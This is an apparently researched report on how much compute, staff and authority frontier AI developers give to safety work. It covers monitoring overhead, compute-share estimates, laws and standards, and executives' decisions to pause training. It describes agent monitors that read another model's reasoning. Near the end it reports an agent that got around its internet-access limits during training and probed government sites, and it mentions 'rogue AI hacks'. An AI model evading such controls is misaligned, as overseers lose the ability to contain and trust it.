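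Three years later, in August 2026, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work while it was holding back some of its training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the system adds about 20%, the same percentage as before, to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the added cost.

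Monitoring takes a lot of compute because one AI model has to review what another does. OpenAI described an earlier monitor for its staff's coding agents in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. The monitor used a top model at maximum reasoning effort to read each agent's whole conversation history, including its private reasoning and the commands it gave to other software. If the August system works similarly, it uses more compute when the agents do more.

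The two figures are percentages of different things. The pledge was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by one date. The overhead is a surcharge on certain work, so its size relative to the whole company depends on how much work the monitors cover. In a company with 100 units of compute, a 20% surcharge would be 6 units if the monitors covered 30 units' worth of work, but 2 units if they covered 10. OpenAI has not published how much work its monitors cover, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real system.

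The two figures also cover different kinds of work. The Superalignment team was doing research that might take years and might fail, while monitoring checks what AI agents are doing now. A company could do either the research or the monitoring well without doing the other. Adding the figures together to claim that OpenAI has at some point devoted 40% of its compute to safety would be meaningless.

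The overhead has a clear advantage over the pledge because it rises automatically when the company does more risky work. OpenAI can still reduce it by covering less work or by using a monitor that needs less compute. If that monitor catches just as much, compute use falls without any loss of safety, which is a good reason not to treat compute use as a measure of how careful a company is.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

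Anthropic has published a figure closer to a true share, estimating that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to track how a company allocates its compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

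This is the most useful number available because its period and denominator are stated and it comes from people who can see the records. But one week may be untypical, since a large training run could lower the safety share and a large round of tests could raise it. Anthropic also made the estimate itself and decided what counted as safety. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like this one from inside the company, which would help with both problems if the evaluators are free to dispute the categories.

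The 6% figure is a share of compute that excludes the chips that serve customers. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must therefore be lower, unless the filters and monitors that run on customer traffic use enough compute to offset this. Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute those systems use or how it accounts for them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI, informing the public about them and advocating regulation, but most people would probably not call 6% substantial. In Anthropic's defence, policy work needs almost no compute, and a researcher who studies the inner workings of a small model may use far less than a colleague who trains a large one. Safety could well take up a much larger share of Anthropic's staff than of its compute. The company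 could show this by publishing the headcount that the Future of Life Institute asked for.

### What the accounts reveal

Financial accounts are more reliable than a columnist's count, at least when a company has to publish them before selling shares. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three developers for which it could find enough data. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed documents for their stock market listings in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports in December 2025 and are less certain.

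| Cost line, as a share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

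The breakdown sorts costs by what the money bought, so spending on risk work is spread across all of these lines. A reader could not calculate a safety budget even from the full accounts. A safety researcher's salary counts as staff, and the researcher's experiments count as research compute. Filters that block dangerous requests run whenever someone uses the model, so their cost probably goes under serving users. Fees for outside testers and lawyers belong under other costs.

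The breakdown still helps show how large the sums are. In 2025 research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, and serving users took the rest. According to You, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If research still took 60% and the July estimate held for the whole quarter, safety work used about $360 million of compute in those three months. If research had fallen to 40% because the company had so many new customers to serve, the figure would be $240 million.

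These are rough estimates, and either assumption could be badly wrong. They suggest that 6% of Anthropic's research compute over half a year is now more than all the compute the company paid for in 2023. The absolute amount determines how many experiments safety researchers can run. But if their task gets harder as the models grow, the share is a better guide to whether they are keeping up, and a team with far more chips than three years ago may still be falling behind.

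Anthropic appears to be limited more by compute than by cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute and will need more. A safety team at such a company is much more likely to run short of compute than of money for salaries. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because the company wants to sound normal to investors.

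### Counting publications

Since budgets are secret, some people look at what the companies publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of publications, which began in 2023. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

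Safety's share had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. Finke was surprised that it had fallen steadily at Anthropic, and concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally. Finke also offered a more innocent explanation for the fall, that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more. If a company publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others one year, then 30 and 70 the next, the safety share drops from 50% to 30% even though the number of safety papers has risen by half.

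Readers raised further objections when Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum. One pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts much of its safety work. Finke agreed and mentioned making a second version. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its language model work between safety and other research.

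The same reader pointed out a more serious problem. Frontier developers publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. They are much freer to publish safety research, which also improves their reputation. This makes safety look like a larger share of their research than it is, probably by a wide margin. The other two errors make the share look smaller than it is, but nobody knows how much they offset this one.

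Finke acknowledged this, calling the study an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the quantity of interest. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlap, or nearly do, and the study counts a short blog post the same as the result of a year's work, so the data can't safely be used to rank the companies. The trend within one company is somewhat more informative, because publishing habits vary less over time than between companies, but Anthropic's second blog makes even its own trend unreliable.

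### Should companies spend a fixed share?

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and a large group of co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A third of the cost of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion, excluding researchers' pay. By the July 2026 estimate, Anthropic would have to multiply its safety share by more than five to reach a third, though "safety and ethical use" is broad enough that some of its other work might count.

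The best reason for reserving a fixed share of research for safety is competition. A company that puts a third of its research into safety while its competitors put in a twentieth will probably fall behind, and its managers know this. A common minimum removes that disadvantage. It also spares safety teams from having to argue with product teams for their share every quarter, so they can plan experiments and hire people for work that takes years. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge, a percentage of the current budget grows with the company.

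Critics can reply that a third is arbitrary, because the right amount depends on what a company is building. A developer of image generators does not need the same proportion as one whose agents can break into computer networks. Funding may also grow faster than the supply of people who can use it well. AI agents could ease that shortage, since they already do some research. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the same July week. But agents need supervision, and using them to meet a spending target might increase the risks the target was meant to reduce.

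Relabelling is the more serious problem. A company that falls short of the one-third target for safety can take work that serves both safety and product development, such as training models to follow instructions, and reclassify it as safety work without changing the work itself. The companies least interested in safety would have the strongest reason to do this.

Two proposals from November 2026 try to get around this by measuring the other side of the ledger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to account for the compute that makes models more capable, with a view to limiting it. The procedure has four steps:

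1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used, the person or account responsible, and the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. It also estimates how many chips stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category.
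4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The proposal counts anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, so a company would gain nothing by describing its instruction training as safety work. In the accompanying hypothetical disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, while safeguards and research with little effect on capabilities take 4% each.

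Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition of capabilities work can capture precisely which activities will end up improving models. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies do capabilities work that the definition misses, and they would largely ignore activities that use little compute. They reject the simplest rule, which is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would leave companies no compute for making models safer. But they admit that narrower exceptions would be easier to enforce.

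Compute freed by a limit on capabilities work may go to customers instead of safety. In another of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, a slowdown cuts the capabilities share of compute from 66% to 20%, and customers end up with 51%. That may be a good outcome, since slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but it would do little for a safety team that needs more compute.

Auditing is also easier for a limit on capabilities work than for a small safety budget. Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even against a company trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily tell whether capabilities work had fallen from two thirds to one fifth. But the same error would be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported for its research in July.

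A single percentage for everything called safety seems too easy to satisfy on paper. Minimums for specific tasks would be more practical. For instance, regulators or companies could require each new model to have testing compute in proportion to its training compute, and a certain number of testers with no product duties. Auditors can check whether tests took place and who ran them. Long-term research is harder to specify this way, so a percentage may still be the best option there, provided that the company publishes its definition and keeps it the same from year to year.

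## What do laws and standards require companies to allocate to risk management?

None of the main AI laws and standards specifies how much a company must spend on risk management. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest, because it requires signatories to give risk staff "appropriate" resources, including compute. California and New York mostly require companies to describe their own arrangements, and the rest are voluntary commitments and guidance. Regulators of large American banks also set no amount, but they protect the independence of the risk function far more firmly.

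| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Amount | Role | Reporting line | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a route to complying with binding law | "Appropriate" | Four responsibilities | Suggested | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | The company describes its own | The company describes its own | State officials, and readers of the published framework |
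| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | The company describes its own | The company describes its own | A new state office |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, since May 2024 | "Sufficient" | The company assigns roles | None | Nobody with formal powers |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, since January 2023 | None | Clear roles | None | Nobody with formal powers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, since December 2023 | What the company needs | Assigned by top management | To top management | A certifier the company hires |
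| US bank rules | Large banks must comply | None | A chief risk executive | Direct access to the board | Government examiners |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms that such models could cause. The Act does not specify how a company should organise this work. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to fill this gap, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

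Signatories to the Code commit to defining "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk, allocating "appropriate resources" to the people who hold them, and promoting a "healthy risk culture". The Code divides these responsibilities into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which correspond closely to the board and the three lines. A company may distribute them to suit its structure.

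The Code also describes one arrangement the Commission will presume is good enough. A board committee oversees the work, and the heads of research and product own the risks their departments create. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or any other main part of the business that could create these risks. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the system is adequate.

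This separation is a safe harbour under the Code, so a company can comply without it. Mia Glaese, whose title at OpenAI covers both research and safety, could not be the monitoring executive under that safe harbour. OpenAI could give the job to somebody else or argue that its own structure is suitable. Merging safety into research does not in itself break the Code, but the company loses the easiest way to comply.

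The Code lists four kinds of resources: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute. It calls for the company's management bodies to oversee how these are allocated. Including compute is valuable because a company cannot satisfy the Code by appointing a safety team and then denying it compute. But the Code defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing the risks. If testers ran out of compute and skipped half their planned tests before a launch, the AI Office would have a good case against the company. It would be much harder for the office to prove that a company should have given safety research 8% of its compute instead of 4%.

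The Code's provision on risk culture is even less strict. It gives examples of good signs, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report well-founded information to the authorities. A company could do badly on one of these and still argue that its culture is healthy.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they have made no promise about resources. Signatories could expect less scrutiny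 and smaller fines.

According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations took effect. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to models, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised that for signatories it would focus on whether they follow the Code.

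The AI Office can see much more than the public. A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk, and the company must keep track of its key risk decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. The public may get only a summary. However, the AI Office may not be able to make good use of its access. When the Code came out, the experts who led work on the chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its existing staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines.

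### California's duty to describe

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies most of its duties to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they approach "internal governance practices to ensure implementation". The framework provisions do not mention staff numbers, budgets or compute, and they do not require anyone in the risk function to be independent.

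SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, which makes the promises in it legally binding. For example, a developer that promised to have six testers with no product duties examine each model for four weeks would break the law by launching after two. If a competitor promised only testing by "qualified staff" for "a suitable period", it could also launch after two weeks, and a violation would be very hard to prove. The law therefore gives company lawyers a reason to remove specific numbers from the framework. A developer can also weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

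SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and far less for the biggest developers.

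A more basic weakness is that a company can comply by honestly describing a tiny risk function. The emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. The state may not hear about failures that would reveal a shortage of testers or monitoring. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026.

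### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report on it. The final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

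The biggest difference between New York's law and California's is who will check compliance. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. Large developers will help fund the office, so its budget may depend less on state finances. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad.

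The department already supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity regulation requires their boards to confirm that management has "allocated sufficient resources" to security. Extending this requirement to AI companies' boards would be a small change, but companies might challenge it as going beyond the Act, which focuses on transparency.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has become the third state with a law of this kind. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

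### Voluntary commitments and standards

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to carry out their safety commitments by, among other things, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The signatories included Meta, a large developer that rejected the EU Code. But no institution decides what is sufficient, and a company that breaks the promise faces only criticism. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks low governance scores, which suggests that many companies did not take the promise seriously, at least in those documents.

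The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that companies document who is responsible for AI risks, that senior executives take responsibility for decisions about them, and that "resources required to manage AI risks are taken into account". A company could follow this last recommendation and still provide very few resources. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to revise the framework, but the requested changes concerned subjects such as misinformation and diversity, not resources.

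To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, a company must determine and provide the resources its AI management system needs and conduct internal audits. Its top management must assign responsibilities and authority. The company can hire an accredited body to certify the system, as Anthropic did in January 2025.

A certifier mainly examines whether the company has a working process for managing risks, within a scope the company has chosen. Certification helps an adopter choose a supplier, since it rules out companies with no process. It is weak evidence about a frontier developer's testing, because the developer determines what resources it needs and will hire too few testers if it underestimates the danger of its models.

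### What a bank-style rule would add

After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators wrote detailed rules on the risk function's place in a large bank's organization. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued standards in 2014 that require the chief risk executive to have "unrestricted access to the board of directors". The board or its risk committee must approve that person's appointment, removal and pay, and no executive of a profit-making unit may oversee the risk function. A separate Federal Reserve rule requires a large bank holding company's chief risk officer to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

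Government examiners check all this from inside the banks, and some work full time at the largest ones. If a bank falls short of the OCC's standards, the regulator can require a plan to fix the problem and enforce that plan by order. The OCC originally applied the standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 it proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt most of the banks now covered.

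An equivalent rule for frontier developers would settle several matters that their own policies leave open. Anthropic's chief executive could not alone remove the Responsible Scaling Officer for refusing to approve a model. OpenAI could not place the people who judge a model's dangers under an executive who also runs research. At both companies, the head of risk could take a dispute to directors without anyone's permission.

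Such a rule would not guarantee the risk function a budget. Nor would it provide a veto, since a bank's chief executive can usually still go ahead. The bank rules depend on a risk executive with direct access to the board being able to complain effectively about a shortage of staff, and on an examiner noticing if the board ignores the complaint. An AI rule with the same reporting line but no examiners would be much weaker. AI companies would also find their risks harder to measure than banks do, because banks can express many of their risks in money and compare them with decades of losses. The evidence on whether independent risk functions have made banks safer is mixed.

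### California's proposal for a minimum share

Two California bills from 7 December 2026 would require companies to do more than describe their arrangements. SB 27 would make very large developers publish monthly reports on how they divide compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services could then require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation, whereas none of the rules in the table sets an amount.

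The office could set a minimum from July 2027, but independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). For those 15 months, the state would largely have to trust the companies' own figures. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing operations. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company would pick the method that makes its research share look smallest, and the same freedom could help it make its safety share look large. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

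Under the other bill, AB 1, state-assigned evaluators would independently oversee large developers, and the emergency office could suspend a model's training, use or release. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. Neither bill is law, and Congress may block them. A bipartisan draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, although nobody had formally introduced it when the California bills appeared.

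### Would stricter rules favour large firms?

Critics of such rules say that only large companies can absorb the cost. Suppose that an independent risk executive, a small staff and an internal audit team cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.025% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million. Lawmakers usually respond with thresholds. SB 53 has a revenue test, and SB 27 would apply to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. The EU Code covers smaller signatories but lets them assign the oversight role to one director. Mowshowitz rejects the idea that the California bills favour the biggest companies, because those are the companies the bills restrict.

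Thresholds address most of the objection about cost, but a small company that falls below them can still build a dangerous model, particularly as training methods improve. Lifland and colleagues fear that large developers will also exploit the exemptions in SB 27, for example by doing their research with models just below the size limit.

The worry about paperwork is harder to answer, because a company could appoint a chief risk officer, hold monthly meetings, keep careful minutes and still launch every model on the product team's schedule. AEI's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing a particular test or compute percentage into a statute, since either could be out of date within a year. It is a much weaker argument against rules on independence. For example, a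 rule on who may dismiss the head of risk does not depend on how a model works, and a regulator can check compliance by reading a contract.

An examiner would have to look at records of the company's decisions to find out whether the risk function is really independent. These should show how often the risk function objected, how often it was refused staff or compute it had asked for, and what happened to the launch date afterwards. If it never objects, the company may be unusually careful, but more often people have probably learned that objecting makes no difference.

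## Do senior executives back risk work when it costs time or revenue?

Executives at frontier developers sometimes put safety ahead of the schedule, but so far mostly for weeks at a time. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training and shelved a model it had planned to release, while Anthropic delayed training its next model. Neither company appears to have lost much ground to competitors as a result. Support seems weaker in research on a wider range of technology companies, where staff who work on ethics and fairness say leaders approve of the work until it threatens a launch.

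### What executives control

Executives affect risk work when they set budgets and launch dates, decide what to reward, choose where to spend their own attention, and override staff who raise concerns. Suppose a company has built an agent that manages files. Two weeks before launch, testers find that it sometimes deletes documents without asking, and they want three more weeks. The chief executive can delay the launch, pay for extra chips and contractors so that the testers finish sooner, or override them and launch on time.

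The chief executive's earlier choices may matter more. Product managers who earn a bonus for launching by the end of the quarter have a reason to call in the testers as late as possible. If the chief executive asks about test results at every monthly review, managers have a reason to involve the testers sooner, and the testers might have found the problem months before the launch date.

These powers can also work against one another. A company can hire 50 testers and still promote people only for launches and user growth. The testers will then keep finding faults that nobody has much reason to fix. Outsiders may see how many testers a company has, but they rarely see its promotion criteria.

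Delaying a launch can be the most expensive way for an executive to support risk work. Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026). If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million, roughly twice the $360 million of research compute that safety work may have used at Anthropic in a quarter. The one-tenth increase is a guess, and the company could recover some of the money by using the chips for something else. But an executive who readily approves a safety budget could still have good commercial reasons to refuse a delay.

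### What risk staff say about their leaders

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, most of them with people who worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These people usually found engineers and product managers friendly but lacked support from higher up, which left them without the authority to demand changes or the money to replace a faulty dataset. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, so almost any serious recommendation meant a delay.

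The companies' reward systems made this worse by judging teams on a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff struggled to show an effect on any of them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the product down would lose less money than leaving it alone, but never saw evidence that concrete. The same intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Someone had once told another interviewee that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the headline numbers.

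Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics teams who had never consulted the company's fairness staff. The director said that fairness problems rarely came up in a well-managed company, but academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found much the same. It drew on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them based in the United States. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, typically from the press or the law. Some staff got people in meetings to listen by asking what would happen if investigative reporters found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers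 had looked into possible bias in models about to go live.

Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without anyone, including executives, being able to overrule them. This would let one mistaken employee end a useful project, so it seems better to give the veto to a committee with clear criteria.

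*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many also described leaders who resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Studies from 2024 and 2025 reported some improvement because more companies had created dedicated jobs, but staffing still varied widely.

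The count of 120 studies is limited evidence, because a study can mention a problem without measuring it. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, with about 27 participants on average, and only two included controlled experiments. The researchers also heard mainly from people whose objections had been overruled. Only four of Ali and colleagues' 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and many of those they approached declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. Executives are sometimes right to refuse a two-week delay, because the objection is weak or a small fix is enough, and interviews with the objectors cannot show how often that happens.

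The research shows that staff at many companies, over at least six years, have seen launch dates take priority over their recommendations. But the research mostly concerns fairness, privacy and transparency. A chief executive who takes little interest in a biased advertising tool might react differently to a model that can break into computer networks, if only because the consequences for the company would be much worse.

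### What the 2022 survey can show

In 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,093 executives at organisations with annual revenue above $100 million, in 22 industries and 96 countries. Most of these organisations were probably AI adopters. According to BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022), 16% of the respondents came from organisations it calls Leaders in responsible AI. Among Leaders, 77% committed material resources to responsible AI, compared with 39% of the others, and 74% had it on top management's agenda, compared with 46%.

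"Material resources" here means training, talent and budget, according to an MIT Sloan article. The same article reports that 47% of Leaders involved the chief executive in the work, more than double the proportion among the rest.

The survey cannot show that money and attention from the top produce good programmes. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022) explain in a note to *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* that an algorithm sorted the organisations into three groups by the scale of their programmes (how much of the company they reached) and their scope (how many policies and kinds of risk they covered). The Leaders were the group with the largest and broadest programmes. A programme that covers a whole company needs staff and a budget, so the link between Leaders and resources is partly true by definition.

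The remaining correlation may exist because executives provided money that allowed the programme to grow, because the programme grew for another reason and then needed more money, or because something else caused both. A bank, for instance, has plenty of compliance staff, and its regulators ask about its models. It could have a large programme and budget even if its chief executive were indifferent to responsible AI.

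If everybody answered the question, about 135 Leaders and 358 other organisations committed material resources. Leaders therefore made up roughly 27% of the organisations that committed resources, compared with about 7% of those that did not. Organisations that committed resources tended to have broader programmes, but nearly three quarters of them still lacked a leading one.

Steven Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, told VentureBeat that companies with mature AI and a leading responsible AI programme reported 30% fewer AI failures than companies with mature AI alone. Failures are a more relevant measure than stated support, but the figure relies on executives' own reports. The true benefit could be larger than 30% if companies with strong programmes notice more of their failures, or smaller if their executives are reluctant to admit them. BCG also has a commercial interest in the finding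 because it sells advice on responsible AI. The survey is good evidence of how many executives said they supported responsible AI in 2022, but we can't conclude much from it about what their support achieved.

### Schedule conflicts at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Decisions where safety conflicts with the schedule are better evidence of executives' support for risk work than survey answers, because the executives have to give something up. There are several early examples from OpenAI, although the accounts come mostly from former employees and unnamed staff.

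When Jan Leike of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he had an interest in how the two companies compared. But his complaint is consistent with reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date in May, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The invitations suggest that executives did not seriously expect the tests to change the date, although the model turned out to pose little catastrophic risk.

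In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. A tester of GPT-4, the company's main model of 2023, had been given six months and recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is a reasonable defence of shorter tests in general, since a computer can do overnight what used to take people weeks, but it is less convincing for dangers that people find only by trying a model in unexpected ways, as the GPT-4 tester's experience illustrates.

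*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which cites the Post's report, argues that managers at frontier developers have incentives to favour short-term revenue over long-term safety. Many of these companies lose enormous sums and depend on the next round of investment, so their executives may see a late launch as a threat to the company's survival.

### Four decisions in 2026

The examples from 2026 point the other way. In each of them, executives stopped or postponed something that the company had planned to do.

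| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and plans for the next launch |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | ChatGPT and the service for business customers |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on a successor, released in November |
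| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI had begun to slow down on 7 August, when it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its Preparedness Framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it announced the wider pause in reinforcement learning. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

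OpenAI wrote of the August pause that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems before other research. Safety researchers therefore got the systems first while they were in short supply, which is a more direct sign of executives' priorities than the length of the pause. The company did not put a figure on the cost, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected to release new models soon, though he said the pause would affect later ones.

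A few days before the pause, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it did not need one, and that its most capable models could continue as long as it followed the safeguards it had described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the role reversal, since Anthropic was known as the more cautious company. By early September, Anthropic was temporarily changing its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

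OpenAI paused training again in late September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI decided to start a new run with more alignment work rather than resume the interrupted one, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Abandoning a run is a clearer sacrifice than pausing it, because the company loses the compute it has already put in. The size of OpenAI's loss is not publicly known because it depends on how far the run had got, which has not been disclosed.

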